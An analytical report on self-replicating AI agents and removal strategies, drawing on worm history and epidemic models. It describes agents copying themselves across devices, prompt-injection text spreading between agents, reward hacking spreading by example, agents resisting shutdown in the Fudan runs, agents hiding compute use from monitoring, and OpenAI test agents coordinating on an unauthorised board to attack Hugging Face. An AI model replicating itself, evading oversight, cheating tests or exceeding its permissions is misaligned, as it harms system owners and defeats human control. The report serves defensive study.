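The Toronto worm needed expensive GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic on whether a self-replicating agent could do without them.

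They first tried running a model on Android TV boxes like those in recent botnets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they used 15 boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, was too large for one box, so each box ran a piece of it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). That is roughly 18 words a minute, slower than most people type.

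A model split this way also stops working when any one of its 15 boxes is switched off, unless the agent keeps spares. In the first Mirai trial, the median infection among home customers who received no warning lasted 66 hours. If TV boxes dropped out independently at a steady rate with that median, a group of 15 would typically lose its first box after about four and a half hours, having produced only about 6,000 tokens. An agent could save itself to each box's storage to survive a restart, or keep spare copies of each piece, but spares would require infecting more boxes.

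In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. An ordinary worm's author has to prepare it for each type of device in advance. An agent that can do this work itself could infect unusual devices that nobody had thought to protect or write a removal tool for.

The spreading test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model completed every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

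Two conditions made this much easier than a real outbreak:

- The researchers had left a port open on each device that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. They describe the result as an upper bound for this reason.
- The imitation devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Shutting down that one server would have stopped the spread.

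A small model that could direct the copying from the infected devices would remove this central point. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and they think small replicators "may be possible soon after". Matching GLM-5.2 would show only that a small model can spread between devices with no login.

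Very small models are still unreliable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory and giving it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal test, and it doesn't show much about models nine or more times as large.

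### How fast such an agent might spread

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices would have a doubling time of days. This is a projection, since there is no such replicator to observe. It depends on how fast the devices run the model, how many vulnerable devices the agent can find, and how often its attempts succeed. Only the first has been measured directly, on the TV boxes. At the measured 0.39 tokens per second, an agent that had to generate 100,000 tokens to infect its next group of devices would take about three days, which is consistent with the estimate.

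If the number of infected devices doubled every three days with nobody removing any, the growth rate β would be 0.693/3, or 0.23 per day. The outbreak would shrink only if the removal rate γ exceeded this rate. If the doubling time were six days, the threshold would be half as high. Even a three-day doubling time is slow for a worm, as the number of Blaster infections initially doubled about every nine minutes.

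However, the growth rate might not stay constant. Nolan reports that small models got better at the setup task when earlier copies had left them notes. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and the best later generation succeeded 84% of the time. A few copies that survived a cleanup could therefore start the next outbreak with what earlier copies had learned. Defenders would need to find and delete the notes as well as the agents.

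### What the sceptics object to

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, argued that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index.

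Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged the missing login in their post, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". So the two sides mostly agree about what happened in the experiment, but disagree about how much it implies about the near future. The missing login is the strongest objection, because getting into the devices could be the hardest part. But many household devices have weak protection or none, as Mirai showed.

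The objection that the agents were told to spread matters less. Worm authors have always wanted their worms to spread, and anyone with an open-weight model could give it the same instruction. The objection matters more for whether an agent would start copying itself without being told to. The Fudan runs are some evidence that it could, although the researchers set up a situation that gave it a reason to.

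Critics also noted that Palisade's targets were easy, and Live in the Future observes that a competent administrator would have patched them. But many administrators don't patch their servers, and about a third of those in Rescorla's study were still vulnerable after a worm had begun using the hole to spread. The Toronto researchers similarly argue that most real attacks use known holes and careless settings.

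Another objection is that being able to copy itself does not make an agent dangerous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a preprint from September 2025 which argued that an agent's autonomy, persistence, goals and access to tools matter far more. Persistence also matters most for cleanup, because a thousand copies that all disappear when their machines restart could be less trouble than ten that survive a restart.

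### Cases outside the laboratory

There seems to be no confirmed case of an AI agent spreading copies of itself outside a laboratory. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat* (2026) notes that the Toronto tests took place in controlled environments and that nobody had reported real-world harm. Such an agent could go unnoticed for a while, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that none exists.

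Agents have accidentally broken into real computers during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company running the evaluation, the test environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a separate incident, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown security hole to get internet access. Breaking in is only one part of self-replication, but a similar mistake during a replication test could release a working worm.

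### Harder to patch out

Patching the vulnerability that Blaster exploited made a computer immune to Blaster, but an agent like the Toronto worm can look for another way in. Such an agent would therefore spread more as the SIS model describes than as the SIR model does, and it could persist indefinitely if defenders cleaned infected computers too slowly.

The Toronto worm could also use security holes that became public after its model's training. The researchers added three machines with holes disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A cleaned, fully updated computer could therefore become vulnerable again within weeks if its owner missed the next update.

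Patching and good security settings would still help a lot. Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, though copies could keep trying. Some machines must have been much harder to take over than others, because the worm had still failed on about ten of the 33 after a week. If every attempt had the same independent chance, five attempts per machine would get into about 94% of them. All 33 had a planted weakness and could reach one another directly. A real company could divide its network into sections and leave the worm far fewer targets.

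This protection may weaken as models improve. In two thirds of the failed attempts to take control, the worm chose a suitable approach but made errors in carrying it out, such as faulty code. The researchers expect newer models to make fewer of these errors.

### Easier to notice

An agent that carries its own model is much larger than older worms. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the smaller one Palisade tested, takes up about 54 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, or about 14 GB if compressed to a quarter of that size. Sending 54 GB over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second takes six hours. An internet provider or a company's network staff could notice a transfer that large.

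Zhou and Freeman point out that an agent could instead download the model again from a public website. This would look ordinary because many people download the same models. It would also make the agent depend on a website whose operator could help defenders, much as npm's staff did by removing infected packages. But the operator would need a way to tell infected machines from legitimate users.

Running the model is also easy to notice because it keeps a GPU busy, uses electricity and slows down the owner's work. Companies usually watch expensive GPU servers more closely than office computers. Conficker, by contrast, used too little of a computer's capacity for many owners to notice. The Toronto researchers warn that a worm with administrator rights could hide its use of computing power from the machine's own monitoring. It would have more difficulty hiding the electricity use or the lost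 performance.

For now, these requirements limit how many machines could run a capable agent, but not how many it could infect, because a copy on a small device can use a model running elsewhere. Defenders might therefore find thousands of infected devices that depend on a few dozen powerful machines, and cleaning the powerful machines first would slow the spread most.

### Removal remains untested

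The Toronto network had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and nobody trying to stop the worm. The researchers measured how many machines the worm reached, but not how many it could keep if defenders tried to remove it. The Fudan team told some agents to avoid being shut down, and some succeeded, but no security team was trying to find every copy.

Reinfection is just as uncertain. Nobody seems to have published reinfection tests for an AI agent like those done for Mirai, although they would be fairly simple to run on an isolated network. The Toronto researchers plan to release their test network, so another group could add defenders who clean machines at a fixed rate and see whether the worm dies out.

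### GovAI's survey on AI-assisted worms

People could also use AI to write ordinary worms that contain no AI. Halstead and Righetti studied this risk in a 2026 report for GovAI, which includes a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). They focused on worms that destroy or encrypt data and on the tools that make such worms possible. Like EternalBlue, these tools can break into widely used software without the user doing anything.

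Survey respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such a tool within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such attacks that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

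Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti advise treating the results as order-of-magnitude guides. They collected the answers between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at turning security holes into working attacks. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

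A worm of this kind could be easier to clean up than the Toronto worm. If it depended on a single vulnerability, a patch would stop it from spreading to updated machines. It could still do most of its damage before anyone installed the patch, as NotPetya did at Maersk.

The survey also included a question about giving trusted defenders a powerful model four months before its public release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was long enough. The history of worms supports those doubts. Defenders could find many security holes in that time, but owners would still have to install the patches, and some of TSMC's factory equipment lacked the WannaCry patch 17 months after Microsoft released it.

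## Instructions that spread from one AI agent to another

The agents in the laboratory break-ins had to install a program, and often a whole model, on each new machine. Text can spread between agents with much less effort because each agent already has a model, either on its own machine or rented from a company that hosts it. If a message persuades an agent to pass it on, and the next agent does the same, the message spreads like a worm without any software being copied.

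In such an outbreak, the infection is in the agents' notes, shared files and old messages, and a new agent can catch it by reading them. There may be no infected program to delete, and the model's parameters don't change.

Agents depend on such notes because a language model starts each session with only its training and the text it receives. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes how these notes let an infection persist. An agent saves an outsider's text to a file, rereads it later, and acts on it, for example by sending it to another agent. Agents reload some files on a schedule, so the text can return without anyone sending it again. The paper identifies 31 places where this could happen in three agent systems, and text spread from one system to another in tests.

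### Morris II and Agent Smith

An early demonstration was Morris II (2024), which *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits to Cohen and colleagues. It spread between email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when writing new ones. An assistant that looked up a malicious message could copy the message's instructions into an outgoing email, along with private information.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results for Morris II, from a controlled test that used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one setup, about one in five generated emails infected a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 steps, the success rate stayed near 100% with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Morris II did not spread on public email.

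In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) infected agents with an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and showed each other pictures from their albums. One agent started with a picture altered so that agents would tend to choose it for their next chat and behave harmfully when they saw it. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the million agents were infected.

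In each round, half the agents ask questions and half answer, and only the one asking can infect its partner. Let c be the share of agents carrying the picture, τ the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner, and ρ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. A pair consists of a carrier asking and a clean agent answering with probability c(1 − c). There is one pair for every two agents, so

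dc/dt = (τ/2)c(1 − c) − ρc

This is the SIS model with a growth rate of τ/2 and a removal rate of ρ. The infection dies out if τ is at most 2ρ. Otherwise it settles at

c = 1 − 2ρ/τ

If carriers infect 80% of clean partners and 10% of carriers recover each round, 75% of agents end up infected. The infection dies out once the recovery rate reaches 40%.

An agent in the simulation recovered only when the infectious picture dropped out of its album, which had a fixed size and discarded the oldest pictures first. The agent could then be infected again. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that would reach the threshold.

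### A cure that spreads

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that needs only a few protected agents. These agents check their own conversations for harmful output. When they find some, they make a harmless picture that the other agents will choose over the infectious one. This cure then spreads from agent to agent the same way the infection does.

The researchers tested Cowpox on 128 agents, four of them protected, against several versions of the attack.

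| Share of agents | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at the peak | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

Cowpox therefore cured most agents but prevented few infections. With 16 protected agents, the peak infection rate fell to about 40%. Each check for harmful output was right only 85% of the time, but this mattered little because protected agents usually encountered the infectious picture several times.

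The immunity is temporary. Agents with small albums soon dropped the cure and became susceptible again. An attacker could also modify the cure to create a new infection, though in the test this second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. All the tests took place in one simulated environment, so Cowpox might work less well elsewhere.

Cowpox also shares a problem with Welchia, the worm that installed patches. The cure would enter agents without their owners' permission. Cowpox is meant for agents on phones and vehicles, most of them outside the defender's control.

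A written warning may be a simpler defence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that spread through chains of agents. The agents met briefly, and each then forgot everything except its files. Adding a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the text.

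Susceptibility also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the text on even without a warning, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such text, but none was very successful. They consider the threat real but limited for now. If a large share of a network became infected, its operators would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the agents still infected would reinfect the ones that had been reset.

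### Cheating that spreads by example

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents without any instruction to pass it on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

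Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differed widely in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, even after seeing another agent's cheating accepted.

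This is learned behaviour rather than a worm. The agents' parameters stayed the same, but the agents learned from the record that cheating worked and that the system accepted it. The cheating code contained no instruction to spread, and in the experiment that checked, every cheating agent had written its own version. Cheating could also start without an example. When agents working alone read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Removing every existing cheat would therefore not prevent new ones.

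### Returning a clean agent to the group

Vaid's results suggest that a clean agent would often start cheating if it joined a group whose record still showed an accepted cheat. Replacing the agent and giving the new one an empty record should work much better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, even with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents with no such history. Vaid did not test whether deleting a cheat from a record that a group was still using would stop the spread.

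The timing of a warning also matters. After one agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Operators should therefore correct the record before adding a new agent, rather than rely on a warning alone.

Unfinished work can have a similar effect. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents take over tasks in which a previous agent was about to do something prohibited. Across four model setups, agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of the tasks they took over. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harmful action. Each setup had only 20 scenarios. The researchers also used a modified model to write the unsafe work, so the results show how susceptible agents are, not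 how often such a problem would spread by itself.

Something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents that OpenAI launched over the following days also joined the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly took part in it.

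The agent that started the board passed its accumulated work to a new agent when its computing budget was running out, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Shutting down the first agent at that point would not have ended its project. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so the spread of instructions between agents does not fully explain their behavior.

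### What a cleanup has to remove

To clean a group of agents, operators have to stop the running sessions, then purge the agents' memories, shared files and message histories, and check the backups. Files that load automatically at the start of each session are more urgent than others. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, agents passed on the text that had infected them in 55% of meetings if it was in such a file, and in 17% if it was elsewhere. The other files still need cleaning, because an agent may open one months later.

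Wiping the agents' entire memory is the safest method, but it also destroys what they have learned about their work. Removing only the harmful entries is difficult, and succeeded 56.1% of the time in the *MemSecBench* (2026) tests. The more common failure was deleting useful memories along with the harmful ones.

Scanning for suspicious text may not help much either. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 harmful entries planted in an agent's memory. The score combined how much harmful material was removed, how much useful material remained and whether the problem came back. Content scanners scored 0.036 out of 1 because many harmful entries looked like ordinary facts. Tracing where each entry came from and restoring an earlier version worked much better. The test's developers also designed memorywire, which records where entries come from, so the result needs independent confirmation.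 Restoring an earlier version also requires a copy that the infection did not reach, as Maersk found after NotPetya.

False alarms become a bigger problem near the end of a cleanup. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) describes a detector that found up to 100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged up to about 7% of clean ones. In that test, 70% of the agents were infected. If only 10 of 1,000 agents were still infected, the same detector could flag about 70 clean agents along with those 10.

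Operators may also have to redo work based on the infected text. *PropGuard* (2026) traces the problem to the agent where it started, repairs that agent's stored information, and reruns the later steps. *INFA-Guard* (2026) replaces the agents spreading harmful messages with clean agents and corrects the replies of those they influenced. Both methods suit a company that controls all the agents, but would be hard to use on agents belonging to strangers.

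Zha and Wang's defence is meant to prevent reinfection. It blocks outside text from returning through a file to a session that can take risky actions. They prove that this stops worms that spread through files, provided the system tracks which text came from outside.

### Personality self-replicators

An agent could also spread by copying the text that defines it. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model run for long periods and use other software. About 50 KB of text, containing an agent's personality, instructions and memories, distinguishes it from other OpenClaw agents. The agent could rent a server, install OpenClaw there, copy the text across and start a second agent that uses the same rented model.

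This text is about a million times smaller than the 54 GB model in the earlier example, so an internet provider probably wouldn't notice the transfer. The agent also doesn't need its own powerful chip. It would look like any other online service that uses a language model.

But the agent depends on more outside companies than an agent that carries its own model. The hosting company can shut down its server, the model provider can refuse its requests, and a bank can block its payments. According to the essay, defenders might also find a security flaw in the agent's software and use it to shut the agent down. If the model provider could tell the copies' requests from those of legitimate customers, it could disable many copies at once, wherever their servers were.

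The main objection is that the agent could switch to an open-weight model, which no single company could cut off. When the essay appeared in March 2026, only the most advanced models could run such agents well, but the essay predicted that open models would catch up. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.2 could direct the copying in Anthropic's spreading test, so switching to an open model was becoming more realistic.

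However, an agent that switches to a model it runs itself becomes as easy to notice as one that carries its own model. It can avoid this by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company, but that company can also cut off its access. Defenders would then have to persuade many companies instead of one to act, much as the Conficker Working Group had to persuade more than a hundred domain registries.

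The new model might also refuse to continue. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, text that spread well with one model could fail completely with another. But an agent could try several models until one complied, and the copies that did this would be the ones that survived. The essay therefore argues for acting early, before many generations of copies have changed their own text and the most persistent have spread.

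## Comparing the cases and estimating how long removing AI agents would take

Nobody has measured how fast defenders could remove self-replicating AI agents, so any estimate has to use rates measured for worms. In the table, "not measured" means no usable figure seems to exist.

| Case | Who controlled the machines | What defenders did | Time to containment | Half-life or cleanup time | Left over | Main cause of reinfection |
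|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | Many owners | Restarted and patched web servers | Under a day, by the worm's own timer | Unpatched share halved in about 30 days | 36% unpatched after four weeks | Missing patch |
| Slammer, 2003 | Many server owners | Blocked its port | About an hour, too late | Not measured | Very roughly 1% after eight years | Missing patch |
| Blaster, 2003 | Homes and companies | Patch, removal tool, firewall on by default | Count fell within 8 hours | 12 hours for four days, then much slower | About 4% after a year | Missing patch |
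| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of owners | Blocked its domain names | About five months | 77 weeks | About 17% of the peak after 195 weeks | Weak or stolen passwords |
| Mirai, trial of 2017–18 | Home customers | Provider quarantined customers | Not measured for the botnet | Median 26 hours (66 if not warned) | 8% after 14 days (26% if not warned) | Same opening left in place |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Owners in 194 countries | Registered the stop address | About 7 hours | Just under two years, from two rough counts | Not measured | Missing patch |
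| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | One company | Rebuilt every computer | Over 2 hours, too late | About five weeks in all | None reported | None reported |
| Emotet, 2021 | Many owners | Police replaced an update | Not measured | Deleted on one date, three months after the takeover | Not measured | Operators rebuilt it through another botnet |
| PlugX, 2020 version | Many owners | Took over an abandoned address, sent deletion commands | About three years, for one of four servers | Not measured | Not measured | Infected USB drives |
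| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | GitHub (packages), victims (keys) | Deleted packages, cancelled keys | 5½ to 11 hours for the main packages | Keys: 10 days (npm), five weeks (cloud) | About half of cloud keys after five weeks | Stored copies and stolen keys |

How quickly defenders contained a worm had little to do with how long cleanup took, and WannaCry is the clearest example. Containment usually required one group that controlled an address, a port or a package registry, while cleanup required every owner of an infected system to act.

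Owners removed worms quickly when they had authority over the infected machines and the infection was stopping their work. At TSMC, the number of machines down with WannaCry halved about every 18 hours. The number of contacts from the rest of the world took roughly 900 times as long to halve, although the worm was much the same. Mirai doesn't fit this pattern, because switching off an infected device was enough to remove the malware.

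The size of an outbreak is a poor predictor of how slowly it will shrink. Asghari and colleagues found that high peaks of Conficker infection were not generally associated with slow cleanup, and that the worm declined fastest in Belarus, where the peak had been well above the median.

The figures in the "left over" column were taken after intervals ranging from two weeks to eight years, so they can't be ranked against one another. Only the Mirai work followed customers for months after cleanup to see how many were reinfected, and there is no measurement of the share left over after the two police operations.

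### From cleanup times to removal rates

If a share s of the infections is left after t days, the exponential curve gives a removal rate of

γ = −ln(s)/t

Quarantine in the first Mirai trial left 8% after 14 days, so γ is 2.53/14, or 0.18 per day, and the half-life is 3.8 days. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Case | Rate per day | Half-life | Time for a million to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|
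| WannaCry at TSMC | 0.92 | 18 hours | 15 days |
| Mirai, quarantined | 0.18 | 3.8 days | 11 weeks |
| Mirai, home customers not warned | 0.096 | 7.2 days | 21 weeks |
| Mirai, businesses not warned | 0.062 | 11 days | 32 weeks |
| Code Red, patching in August 2001 | 0.023 | 30 days | 20 months |
| Conficker, median country | 0.0013 (0.009 per week) | 77 weeks | 29 years |

The last column assumes that the rate never changes and that nothing new gets infected. Neither is safe to assume.

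The Mirai cleanup was very uneven. Half of the quarantined infections were gone within 26 hours, which is a removal rate of 0.64 per day. At that rate, about one customer in 8,000 would still have been infected after two weeks, but one in 12 actually was.

Çetin and colleagues also report that 88% of the quarantined customers were clean by day five, compared with 60% of those who got no warning. From then until day 14, the cleanup rates were about 0.045 per day for the quarantined group and 0.048 for the unwarned one. Quarantine therefore seems to have sped up cleanup only in the first five days. The notice may not have reached the customers who were still infected after that. Customers could also leave quarantine without cleaning anything, and the provider released everyone automatically after 30 days.

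If the removal rate stays at 0.18 per day, a million infections take 11 weeks to fall to one. If 8% remain after two weeks and the rate is 0.045 from then on, it takes almost nine months. The slower rate is uncertain because it is based on only about two customers, in a group of 40, getting clean between day five and day 14.

Even the 92% is uncertain. It represents 37 of 40 customers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 98%, so the half-life could be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.1 days.

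Conficker's decline was steadier. Asghari and colleagues found that its rate of decline stayed close to a constant percentage for almost four years. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for failure rates that change with age, fitted worse in almost every country. Perhaps the owners who were going to act quickly had done so before the peak.

### When removal beats copying

An agent that keeps copying itself adds infections while defenders remove them. In the SIS model, in which a cleaned machine can catch the infection again immediately, removal wins only if its half-life is shorter than the agent's doubling time. Call the half-life h and the doubling time D. Since γ = 0.693/h and β = 0.693/D, the share of vulnerable machines that stays infected when removal loses is

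I/N = 1 − γ/β = 1 − D/h

Zhou and Freeman projected a doubling time of "days" for an agent on household devices, but nobody has observed an actual doubling time. The doubling times below are illustrations, not forecasts. Where removal outpaces spread, the table gives the time for a million copies to fall to about one, assuming that uninfected targets stay plentiful.

| Doubling time (illustration) | Mirai rate with quarantine | Mirai rate, not warned | Conficker rate |
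|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 22% stay infected | 58% stay infected | 99% stay infected |
| 5 days | Cleared in about 11 months | 31% stay infected | 99% stay infected |
| 10 days | Cleared in about 4 months | Cleared in about 17 months | 98% stay infected |

Near the threshold, a small change in the doubling time greatly changes the estimate. With quarantine, removal would take 11 months if the agents doubled every five days, but more than five years if they doubled every four. The half-life is also so uncertain that the trial can't show whether quarantine would remove agents that double every five days faster than they spread. If the half-life were 6.1 days, it would not.

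These figures are slightly too pessimistic because they count some reinfection twice. Çetin and colleagues counted customers as never cleaned if they soon reappeared, so the 0.18 already includes some reinfection, and the model then adds the agent's reinfections.

Incomplete coverage, by contrast, slows removal, and its effect is much larger. The provider's list of infected customers showed only about a tenth of the infections on a given day. If defenders can act on only 10% of the copies at a time and nothing else removes the rest, the average removal rate drops to 0.018 per day and the half-life becomes 38 days. A million copies would then take about two years to clear, even if they had stopped spreading. If the copies doubled every five days, defenders would need to see at least 77% of them to remove them faster than they spread. If they doubled every three days, even full coverage would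 not be enough.

The 38-day estimate also depends on the visible tenth changing over time, as the provider's list did, so that every infected machine eventually shows up. If defenders always saw the same tenth, they would clean those machines and the other 90% would stay infected.

The model also assumes that defenders clean a fixed fraction of infected machines, however many there are, but a real provider has limited staff and quarantine places. Çetin and colleagues mention that the provider's quarantine network was sometimes full, and that customers then got only an email, which had no detectable effect in the trial. That provider quarantined 97 Mirai customers in five months. A million copies doubling every five days would infect about 139,000 machines a day, and defenders would have to clean more than that each day to shrink the outbreak. A provider might well be able to remove a small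 outbreak but not a large one of the same agent.

### Where the comparison with worms breaks down

The Mirai rates depend on restarts, but an agent that has saved itself and its model to disk could start again when the machine does. If restarts account for all the cleanup in the unwarned group and quarantine simply adds to it, quarantine contributes 0.18 − 0.096 = 0.084 per day. A persistent agent would then have a half-life of about eight days instead of 3.8, and quarantine would no longer outpace a five-day doubling time. With 10% coverage, the half-life would be 82 days rather than 38. This subtraction is crude, but small changes in h can have a large effect on I/N = 1 − D/h.

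If the owners also noticed nothing and nobody quarantined their machines, Conficker would be the better guide. So removing a million copies from strangers' machines could take several months, if the agent spreads slowly and a restart removes it, or might never be finished. A company that could wipe every machine it owned might need only five weeks, as Maersk did.

AI agents would probably run on different machines too. Most addresses with Mirai traffic were in home broadband networks, and only 0.2% belonged to hosting companies. An agent that needs a powerful GPU would be better suited to a hosting company's network. That could make removal quicker, because a hosting company knows its customers and can switch a server off. But it could also make removal slower, because businesses tend to leave their equipment running, and they took longer than homes to get rid of Mirai.

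Exponential decay also can't predict when the last few copies will disappear, because that depends on a few particular machines and whether anyone ever finds them. One computer with the wrong date would have been enough to restart the Code Red outbreak. The model omits copies that aren't infecting anything, such as one on a backup disk, even though they could restart an outbreak. Figures such as 29 years are therefore better read as "decades, and then an unknown further time" than as an end date.

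The spreading and removal rates would also change over time. Asghari and colleagues considered it acceptable to assume constant rates for a few weeks, the length of the early Code Red and Slammer data, but not for six years. When they fitted the SIR model to Conficker, they also found that in some countries different combinations of spreading and removal rates matched the counts equally well.

Defenders tracking an agent would have the same difficulty. If the number of copies is falling by 4% a day, defenders could be removing 18% a day while the agent adds 14%, or removing 6% while it adds 2%. The counts would be the same in both cases, but if the agent then found a way to spread twice as fast, the first outbreak would start growing again and the second would keep shrinking.

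An adaptive agent makes such a change quite likely. It could find new ways into machines, which would raise β, and learn to survive restarts or hide from the machines' owners' tools, which would lower γ. Its rates might change every week, whereas a worm's changed when its author released a new version, as with Conficker C.

Speeds measured in the laboratory may still be a poor guide to β outside it. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker tended to grow more slowly in countries with faster broadband (a correlation of −0.30), even though faster connections should help a worm spread. They attributed this to other differences between the countries, such as wealth. How well people maintained their computers apparently mattered more than how fast the worm could send copies.

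### Whether patching has become faster

Defenders can also use AI to find security holes before attackers do. An emergency in October 2026 tested this. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two holes, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in.

The underlying bugs were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several of them in 2024, couldn't exploit them, and left them unfixed. In 2026 a team at Calif worked out how to exploit them, with some help from AI. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, then spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October.

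Attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the PHP fix came out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Even owners who installed the fix immediately did so after the attacks had begun. Blaster, by contrast, appeared 26 days after its patch, and WannaCry about two months after.

Filters in front of the servers covered part of the gap. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's firewall rule was running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. But filters could be bypassed. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) recounts that someone got past Cloudflare's filter after the company invited the public to try.

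The mass break-in that many people expected did not happen in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, while officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. Japan's banks had gone offline anyway. By 26 October, one research network had recorded over 50,000 attempts from more than 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes included 35 on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets.

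There was no sign of a worm either. CrowdSec saw a steady 130 or so new attacking addresses a day from Friday to Sunday. A worm would have made that number climb, because the machines it infected would have joined the attack. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the operators of at least one Mirai botnet did try to exploit the new holes within two days of the fix.

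It is hard to know how much fast patching contributed to the quiet week. The holes were difficult to exploit, which Whittaker counts as luck, and the biggest hosts had fixes in advance. Either could explain it. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or "mass hysteria".

Some owners moved faster than in the past. Deniz's team upgraded more than 300 websites in 24 hours, because it had a list of which version each server ran and could update them automatically. In Rescorla's 2002 study, administrators fixed 16% of servers on the first day, which would be about 48 out of 300. But Deniz's post promotes the tool the team used, and people whose upgrades take weeks are less likely to write about them.

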